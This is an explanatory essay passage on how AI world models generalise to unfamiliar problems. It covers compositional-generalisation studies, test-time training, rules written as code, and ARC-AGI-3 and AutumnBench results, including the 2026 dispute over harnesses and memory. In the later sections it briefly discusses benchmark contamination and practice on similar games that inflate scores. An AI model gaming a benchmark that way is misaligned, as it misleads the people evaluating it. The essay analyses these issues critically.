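Later studies found that this condition is quite restrictive. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the training grammars with the 200 that Lake and Baroni had held back for validation. If we ignore which word had which meaning, 179 of the 200 used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The network could have memorised these combinations and used the examples only to match words to operations. It still got only 41% of answers right on the hardest of these grammars, where it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "three times".

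In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) kept the grammar and examples from the comparison with people but generated 100 new instructions. They tested each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one instruction, its accuracy was 62% when the colour that had appeared only by itself was green, but 16% when that colour was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%. The choice of colour should make no difference, so the network had not fully separated the rules from the words and colours.

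It also failed to learn simple variations on familiar rules. In training, every operation produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a word that meant "repeat three times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times" or one that left a colour as it was. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn "repeat four times", although its training included three and five. A learner that treats the number of repetitions as a variable should find four no harder than five.

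Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give people these new instructions, though they strongly suspect people would do better. They also argue that even perfect answers would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's original challenge, which was to explain why no mind understands only one of the two sentences. That objection concerns theories of the human mind. The failures with repetition matter more for world models, because they resemble a model of the lift that works for five floors and seven but not for six.

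### Fine-tuning on the puzzle itself

Lake and Baroni's network cannot change its parameters for a new problem. Test-time training lets a network do this. The winning entry in the 2024 ARC Prize used it on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver has to apply it to another grid. The puzzles are static, unlike the later ARC-AGI-3 games, in which the solver has to act to find out the rules.

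The example pairs include their answers, so a system can train a network on them without access to the answer to the puzzle. The system makes altered copies of the pairs, for instance by swapping colours or rotating the grids, briefly fine-tunes the network on them, and then uses it to predict the missing grid. The winning entry also relied on extensive earlier training on similar puzzles, a search through several possible answers and a method for choosing between them.

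In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much test-time training helps on a simpler family of puzzles. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects move down one cell, green objects flip over, and any object that shares the grid with a grey diagonal shape grows upwards. Twelve examples show these changes one or two at a time. The test grid contains a green L and the grey shape, so the network has to make all three changes. In an easier version, three examples show all three changes together.

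| Model | All three changes shown together | Changes shown singly or in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter model from the ARC Prize entry | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same model with test-time training | Not tested | 78.2% |
| Small network trained by meta-learning | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The 8-billion-parameter model could imitate a combination it had seen but could not assemble one from its parts until it had trained on the examples. Before this extra training, its most common mistake was to make only one of the three changes. Afterwards, it was to make only two.

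The last row shows a network trained with Lake and Baroni's meta-learning method. It has only 5.7 million parameters, but it was trained on more than 80,000 puzzles of exactly this type. The general models, which date from early 2025 or before, had no such training, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better. The meta-learned network also relied heavily on examples that combined two changes. Averaged over four ways of dividing the data, its accuracy was 87% with the full set of examples and 21% without those pairs. It had therefore learned mainly to extend a combination of two changes to three, and was much worse at combining three changes that it had seen only separately.

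It is also unclear how much the larger model learned about each puzzle. Mondorf and colleagues say the extra training used the examples from the test set, so the model may have learned mostly how this family of puzzles works. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning the orbit network on a small dataset damaged what it already encoded, and test-time training carries the same risk. A developer can limit the harm by restoring the original parameters after each puzzle.

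### Writing the rules as a program

A world model can be a program outside the neural network. A language model writes code for the transition function T. Other software compares the code's predictions with what happens and sends any errors back to the language model. Once the code predicts accurately enough, a planner runs it to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Take an agent that starts on floor 1 of the five-storey lift with an empty program and can read the floor display:

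| Presses | What happens | The program after any revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Up" leads from floor 1 to 2 | up: s + 1 |
| 2 | "Down" leads from 2 to 1 | down: s − 1 |
| 3 | "Down" on floor 1 does nothing, but the program predicted 0 | down: max(s − 1, 1) |
| 4 to 7 | "Up" leads to floors 2, 3, 4 and 5, as predicted | No change |
| 8 | "Up" on floor 5 does nothing, but the program predicted 6 | up: min(s + 1, 5) |

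After eight presses the program is correct for every possible journey. It needs so few presses because the language model guesses from one press that "up" adds a floor everywhere. This inductive bias comes from the huge amount of text and code the model has already processed. Counting only the eight presses therefore understates the total data, much as counting only ten hours of driving lessons understates a teenager's preparation.

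*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes TheoryCoder, which models a new problem as a Python program. TheoryCoder collects the program's errors and has a language model revise the code until the errors are gone or a fixed budget runs out. A high-level planner then picks a series of abstract steps. A breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences of actions before longer ones, uses the program to turn each step into actions.

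WorldCoder, a 2024 system, also writes code for the reward. According to *Schema* (2026), WorldCoder evaluates programs by their agreement with past experience and by an "optimistic planning criterion". This criterion favours programs under which some plan would earn the reward. That gives the agent a reason to try the plan, and a failure shows what the program got wrong.

Planning with a program can be slow, because the planner has to search before every decision. *Code to Control* (2026) avoids this by having the language model write the controller itself, so the code chooses actions directly. This took 120 calls to the language model in total across six games. On three of the games, the written controllers outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, even after PPO had trained for 20 million steps, and they used far fewer interactions. This is good evidence that code can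 reduce the experience an agent needs, but only indirect evidence for world models written as code, because these programs are controllers.

### Why a correct program extrapolates exactly

The program "x × x" does the same multiplication at 10 as at 1, so it returns 100, whereas the ReLU network's straight line gave 36. The lift program also runs the same code at every press, so no error builds up over a long journey.

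A program can also be easy to correct. If the building gains a sixth floor, changing 5 to 6 in one place fixes every prediction that depends on it. If the lift starts moving two floors at a time, changing the program's step from 1 to 2 is enough, provided both buttons use the same value. Kumar and colleagues want networks to store each concept once in the same way. But a language model can write a fractured program, with a separate line for each floor, that fits the same observations.

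A wrong program extrapolates just as exactly as a correct one. A program that contains only the counting rule will make the same error every time a useless press occurs. Such a program can still fit past observations, so the agent has to look for situations in which the remaining candidates predict different outcomes.

### Noise, images and missing objects

The simple version of this method fails on the worn button on floor 3, because a program that gives a single answer can't match both of the button's outcomes. A language model told to remove every error might start listing individual presses, which amounts to memorisation. A better program gives floor 4 a probability of 70%. Later systems can make such predictions. *Schema* describes PoE-World (2025), which combines several programs, called experts, into one model that outputs probabilities. It also describes *One Life to Learn* (2025),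 which studies random environments that an agent explores without guidance.

An event that looks random may have a cause that the program leaves out. Suppose the lift ignores all buttons while its door is open, but the program's state records only the floor. The agent presses "up" on floor 2 and nothing happens. A revision that explains this will contradict the earlier occasions when "up" worked. A system called Alice (2026) treats such conflicts as a sign that the state is missing a distinction, and explores to find it. This only works if the agent can observe the door in some form.

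Raw images make the problem harder. The function T takes a floor number, but a camera supplies pixels, so another part of the system has to find the lift and work out the floor. If it misreads the display, even a correct program gives the wrong answer. Turning a known state into a picture is easier. In *Code World Model* (2026), a language model maintains the state and rules of a visual world as code, and a video model turns the state into realistic images. The code can keep track of details that the video model might lose.

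### Whether networks can write unfamiliar programs

All of this depends on the language model proposing the right program. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) tested how far this ability extends in networks whose training data they controlled. Given 1,000 pairs of numbers (x, y), the networks had to write the formula that produced them. The formulas contained up to six operations, such as addition, division, sines and square roots. The researchers listed about 7 million of these formulas and trained each network on a million.

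They measured a formula's unfamiliarity in two ways, by its behaviour, which is the shape of its graph, and by its structure, which is how its operations fit together. For example, x and (x + x) − x behave the same but have different structures. For each measure, they trained on formulas from the central 80% of the collection and tested on the outer 20%.

| Test formulas | Right on the first attempt | Right within ten attempts |
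|---|---|---|
| Familiar behaviour | 13.1% | 35.9% |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | 13.1% | 36.6% |
| Familiar structure | 18.8% | 41.6% |
| Unfamiliar structure | 13.0% | 30.5% |

The networks performed equally well on familiar and unfamiliar curves when the formulas had a familiar structure. Unfamiliar structures reduced success on the first attempt by about 30%. Larger networks did better on both kinds of structure, but the gap between the two widened. The unfamiliar formulas that the networks got right also tended to be closer to the training data than the ones they got wrong.

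Variety in the training data again helped networks generalise. Networks trained on formulas with varied structure and behaviour succeeded about 19% of the time on all three types of test set. Networks whose training data varied mainly in behaviour succeeded 30.5% of the time on tests similar to that data, but only about 10% of the time on the others.

Voigt and colleagues recommend combining networks with a search for new structures, and the last column of the table supports this. A system can run each proposed formula on the 1,000 pairs and keep one that fits, so it needs no outside help to choose among ten attempts. With ten attempts, the networks did better on unfamiliar structures than with one attempt on familiar ones. The experiment did not let the networks reason in steps or revise a formula after seeing its errors, as TheoryCoder's language model does. The networks were also small,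 with at most eight layers. The results are therefore evidence about a network's first guesses, and much weaker evidence about a large language model that can test and correct its code.

### Phone screens written as code

Code can also describe a state instead of a rule. In *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, Koh, Han and colleagues (2026) built gWorld, which predicts what a phone will show after a tap or other action. Given a picture of the current screen and the action, gWorld describes the expected change in words, then writes web code for the next screen, which a browser turns into a picture. This suits phones because browsers draw text clearly, while image generators often make it illegible.

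The researchers trained existing vision-language models on 260,000 examples from recordings of people and software using phones. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, converted the recorded screens into code. Three AI models judged whether each predicted screen was a correct result of the action. The table also shows how closely the predictions resembled the true screens, as measured by a standard comparison of image features.

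| Model | Judged correct | Similarity to the true screen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit, an image generator | 13.4% | 65.2% |
| Emu3.5, an image generator | 25.8% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B, gWorld's starting point | 52.5% | 63.3% |
| gWorld 32B | 79.6% | 71.4% |

Emu3.5 came close to gWorld on visual similarity because it mostly copied the current screen. Many actions change only a small part of the screen, so a copy looks nearly right even though it misses the action's effect. Visual similarity therefore hid the failure to predict changes, much as accurate next-move predictions hid poor maps in the taxi study.

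One of the AI judges was the same Gemini model that had prepared the training data, which weakens the evaluation. Twelve people who ranked the predictions also put gWorld 32B first, but they ranked the smaller gWorld 8B almost level with Qwen3 VL 235B. The AI judges had scored those two models at 74.9% and 51.5%, so the automatic scores may exaggerate some of the differences.

Predicting the screen helped agents choose actions. Given three possible actions, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right one 52.5% of the time when it scored the actions directly, and 69.9% when it first saw gWorld 8B's prediction for each. With GPT-5 Mini, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 67.2%. The right action was always among the three, which is not guaranteed in ordinary use.

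gWorld writes new code for every screen, and the network decides what that code should show, so its predictions can be wrong even though code is exact. It leaves no program of the phone's rules that a planner could run or a person could correct. gWorld 32B scored 79.9% and 75.7% on two sets of recordings from sources outside its training data, one of them from Korean apps. These apps are new but follow many familiar conventions, so the result is closer to combinatorial generalisation than to learning a new kind of interface.

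### Symbols with the wrong meanings

Systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules are called neurosymbolic. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) say it is a promising hypothesis that these systems generalise better outside the training distribution, with encouraging results in structured tasks. Some systems that learned to sort short lists, add short numbers or solve puzzles with a few discs could then handle longer lists, longer numbers or more discs. In each case the rules stayed the same while the problem grew, and such problems give a correct program its greatest advantage. Marra and colleagues work in the field and describe their paper as a set of perspectives from a workshop, not a full survey.

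They identify getting the network and the rules to give symbols the same meaning as a major challenge. Suppose a network reads three pictures of handwritten digits, and its only training signal is the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every picture as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. The rule, though correct, does not determine what the symbols refer to. A JEPA encoder collapses in much the same way when it outputs zero for every image.

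Such "reasoning shortcuts" can go unnoticed for a long time. A driving system may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since it has to stop for both. It will pass any test in which the two have the same consequence. But if engineers reuse it in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights, it may fail to stop for pedestrians. Labelling each intermediate symbol would prevent this, but labelling takes work, and developers claim that one advantage of neurosymbolic systems is that they need few labels.

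Exact reasoning can also require a great deal of computation, because the number of possible symbol combinations grows quickly. Approximate methods are faster but may lose some accuracy or guarantees. Marra and colleagues reject the stronger claim that neurosymbolic methods cannot scale, citing a protein-design system that trained on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids.

They also reject the idea that the symbolic part must be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly with its inputs, as gradient descent requires. Suppose a network reads two digits as 3 and 5, but the correct sum is 7. A separate reasoning program can find that 3 and 4, or 2 and 5, would fit, and the network can train on the more plausible pair. Gradient descent then adjusts only the network, so the reasoning program can be ordinary code.

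## How people and AI systems handle unfamiliar problems

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 computer games without instructions. Members of the public who finish a game typically take about eight minutes. The best AI model scored 0.50% at the release. In September another model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

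### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The game waits for each move, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules from earlier levels. The designers tried to rely only on very basic knowledge. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it helps to know that objects persist and collide, that shapes can rotate and that some things pursue goals. Players do not need to know letters, or that green means "go".

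In LS20, one of the 25 public games, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. In level 2, the player must rotate the symbol and reach the goal before energy runs out. Refuelling stations along the way work only once each. In level 3, the player discovers that something else can change the symbol's colour. By level 5, the marker that rotates the symbol is moving, so the player has to time its arrival. Random moves win the first level about once in 355 attempts. For harder levels, the foundation's limit on random wins is one in 10,000.

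*Schema* presents a system that writes a program of each game's rules, and tests it on LS20 with parts removed. The system normally stops when a prediction turns out wrong. When this check was removed, the agent assumed in level 2 that it could reuse the refuelling stations. It made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Another test, without the planning software, showed that an accurate model was of limited use without a good way to search it. At the start of level 5, the agent's program correctly reproduced all 252 earlier moves that were checked, yet the agent took 233 moves to finish the level, compared with 65 for the complete system.

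### How the scoring works

The score for each level compares the number of moves the AI takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

Only moves in the game count, so an AI can think for any length of time between them. An AI that takes 20 moves on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25% for that level. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus, but it cannot make up for unfinished levels.

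Later levels count for more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. Take a short game of five levels. An agent matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many moves on level 4 and never finishes level 5. Its score is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47%

A system that finished only the first level of a game, at the human pace, would score 6.7% on that game. An average of 0.50% is equivalent to doing this in about one game in 13 and scoring zero in the rest.

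The foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of the group, but one person who tried them all would probably fail at some. The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished the level, so it excludes those who failed. It was harder to beat at launch, when The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that it was the second-best result among the ten players.

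### Why people learn new games quickly

People start a new game already knowing a lot that helps them play it. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the look of a simple video game so that players could no longer rely on what they knew about objects. The rules stayed the same, but the time players needed rose from about two minutes to more than 20. ARC-AGI-3 games don't draw on cultural knowledge, but people can still use what they know about objects, space and goals. The eight minutes they spend on a game therefore don't include the time they spent learning these things beforehand.

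People also experiment deliberately. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, observed this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds that range from board games to simulated plant growth. A learner first explores a world with no goal and no score. It can return the world to its starting state whenever it likes, and it decides when to stop. It then takes one of three tests:

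- **Prediction.** The learner watches a sequence with parts of the picture covered and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options. For the lift, this would mean working out the floor with the display covered.
- **Planning.** The learner has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, as a passenger has to reach a given floor.
- **Change detection.** One rule changes partway through, and the learner has to identify when. A lift might start to move two floors at a time. An answer that is too early scores nothing, and a late one earns partial credit.

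A player can win an ARC-AGI-3 level without understanding every rule, so AutumnBench is a more direct test for a world model.

The researchers recruited 517 people online and gave each problem to 20 of them. Many participants seemed to make little effort, so the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts. By this measure, people scored 90.2%. The best of the five original models, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 39.9%, doing best at planning (55.8%) and worst at change detection (19.8%).

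The comparison favours people because the human score combines good attempts by different participants, while each model had one attempt per problem and received the grids as text. The 50-point gap is still too large to dismiss, but Opus 4.6 is the model that scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, so the result is weak evidence about September's models.

When Warrier and colleagues counted the different actions that people and models tried, resets made up about an eighth of people's actions, and waiting to see what happened made up another eighth. The two together came to less than 7% for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which makes sense if they wanted to change one thing and compare the results. The models repeated far less. The researchers note that resetting is only correlated with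 better learning, and that they would need to control the resets to show causation.

Poor exploration explains only part of the gap. o3 triggered 78% of the rules during exploration, compared with 92.5% for people, but its score was less than a third of theirs. Models often kept applying a rule after seeing evidence against it. In the prediction test, some identified the contradiction between the new frames and the rule they had learned, but answered according to that rule. Warrier and colleagues also gave a simple software agent the exact program behind each world, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three tests.

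### Errors in human world models

People's models of familiar things are often wrong. San Diego is east of Reno, Nevada, but many people think it is west because California is west of Nevada. Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe, who described this mistake in 1978, concluded that people work out the direction between two cities partly from the positions of their states. The resulting mental map is inconsistent, much like the maps Vafa and colleagues drew from the taxi networks' routes.

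People also make mistakes about simple physics. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube lying flat. Many drew a curved path, although the ball goes straight. These students had watched balls roll all their lives, so extensive experience does not guarantee that people, or video models, will learn the correct law of motion.

It is fairer to compare people and AI systems on how well they recover from errors than on whether they are perfectly consistent. Someone who misjudges the direction of Reno can correct the mistake by reading a road sign, but the neural networks trained on shortest taxi routes usually failed after one detour.

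### The results of 2026

These are the best official scores on ARC-AGI-3's private games, with the model keeping only the notes it chose to write:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

At first, new models brought no progress on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 of their games and lists a common failure called "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which the model correctly identified what an action did but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

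AI models may also have had trouble reading the pictures in ARC-AGI-3. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, rewrote five of the ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of characters. People needed fewer moves than the models in the original games, but *DiG-bench* did not find this advantage in the text versions. The two versions were not exactly equivalent, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that perception was not the limit, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with software built by researchers at Duke University. But that software let the model analyse the grids with code, which may have helped it to see them.

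Claude Opus 5 was the first model to make large gains. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it turned games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself. GPT-6 Astra developed this further. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of its notes, which record where things are, what each control does and what to do next. One plan, in a shorthand Astra invented while playing, reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. Such notes are a world model that Astra writes down during the test instead of bringing it from training.

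### What the two harnesses keep

A harness is the software that passes a game's pictures to a model, manages the model's memory and sends its moves back to the game. The foundation now reports results from two harnesses, which differ in what the model retains between moves.

In the Standard harness, the model loses its hidden reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chooses to write in its reply, like a person who forgets everything between moves except what is on a notepad. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features. It preserves the hidden reasoning and, when the record of the game grows too long, compresses the older parts, a process called compaction.

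| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The dispute over memory began before Astra. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official test had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, against 7.8% officially. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title claims a threefold one, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

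Chollet responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, but that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are not allowed. The foundation had good reason to exclude custom harnesses. The Duke software that raised a score from 0% to 97.1% on one game left it at 0% on another. The foundation has also released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

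The Provider Adapter contains no such knowledge of the games, and the network's parameters are the same in both harnesses. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore suggests that Astra could usually work out the rules, but often lost track of what it had learned when it had to choose what to write down. This is a weakness, since deciding what matters is part of modelling a world. The human players did not have to make that choice. They had no notepad but could remember the whole game, so the Provider Adapter matches the human test more closely on memory.

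TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts more weight on the software. It notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also corrects a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. But the title overstates the harness's role. In the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which only a change in the model can explain.

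Astra may still have reasoned with the "none" setting. In the Standard harness, it scored higher with that setting than with low effort, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Harnesses that do more than preserve memory can help weaker models too. On the public games, *Schema* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in one that had it write the rules as a program, test that program and search it. To see which parts mattered, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. Its score fell from 72.9% to 58.8% when it described the rules in prose instead of code, and to 52.4% when nothing stopped a plan after a wrong prediction, which suggests that noticing errors promptly helped at least as much as writing exact rules. These scores are not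 comparable with the official results because public games are easier than private ones.

### The case for scale and reinforcement learning

Many proposals for better world models assume that designers must supply something ordinary networks lack. The opposing view is that larger networks, more data and more reinforcement learning will be enough. On this view, a network does not need a model of every world in advance, because reinforcement learning on many problems with checkable answers rewards it for exploring, testing guesses and revising them, and these habits carry over to problems it has never seen.

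The results of 2026 are the best evidence for this position. In its paper on the benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that reasoning models remained tied to subjects on which they had extensive knowledge and clear feedback. Six months later, it described Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Trying every option at random would take far more moves, so Astra must have had a usable model of most games soon after starting them.

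The foundation had expected people to need fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. At least for short games, and counting only what happens during play, this result contradicts Sutskever's 2025 complaint that models generalise far worse than people.

Anthropic has not explained how it improved Opus 5, and the scores do not show how much of the gain came from a bigger network, more reinforcement learning, better memory or more relevant practice.

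Practice on similar games is the most serious alternative explanation. The foundation believes such practice inflated scores on the earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, while solving one of them, used the benchmark's own number code for colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had mentioned the code or the benchmark. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, so that the benchmark's problems are no longer unfamiliar to it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them deliberately different from the public ones, but a developer could still train a model on games of the same general kind.

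Some evidence suggests that Opus 5, which was developed after the games became public, benefited from this. It scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, about the same as Fable 5. It improved on its predecessor by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

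Practice on grid games alone, however, is unlikely to explain Astra's results on DiG-bench, which appeared only in August 2026 and uses strings of symbols instead of coloured grids. In one game, for example, the player submits strings to find out which satisfy a hidden rule, then has to classify new ones, losing a life for each mistake. *Schema* reports that Astra, with no special harness, won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort and 11 at medium effort. But OpenAI may have trained Astra on many other kinds of game.

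**Computing cost** is a less fundamental objection, but Astra cost far more than human players. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered all 55 games in the private set used for such tests. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Prices for a given ability may fall, so the cost matters more for practical use today than for judging what such systems can learn.

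The number of moves Astra needs to learn a new game doesn't include its earlier training. By this measure, Astra learns from as little experience as people do, but the measure doesn't show whether the training that made this possible was as efficient as human learning in childhood.

The games are also simpler than most real situations. ARC Prize says that their rules involve no chance and their goals are fixed, and that it does not claim Astra is AGI. The benchmark would exclude a worn button that works 70% of the time, or a task with no definite end. AutumnBench includes 17 worlds with random events, so it is a useful next test for the models that have mastered ARC-AGI-3.

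### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are another kind of unfamiliar problem, since no training data can contain the answer. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved several, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture states that every graph without a bridge (a link whose removal would cut off one part from another) has a set of closed loops that together use each link exactly twice. In a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a set, because every edge borders two faces.

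A correct proof of such a statement would be strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat what they have read, because the model must at least have combined known methods in a new way. Mathematics also lets a system make many attempts and keep one that passes a check, much as the networks that Voigt and colleagues trained could test each formula against the data.

But a proof is not evidence of a physical world model. The definitions state everything that matters about a graph, so the solver does not have to find objects in a picture, estimate a weight or discover how things move. In LS20, by contrast, the player can see the objects but does not know the rules. The same GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official test. OpenAI cites the contrast between the proof and this score as a reason to suspect the harness, and its own settings did raise the score. Even success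 at both would not show whether the model could predict how far a glass will slide along a wet table, because that depends on quantities that neither a theorem nor a grid game contains.
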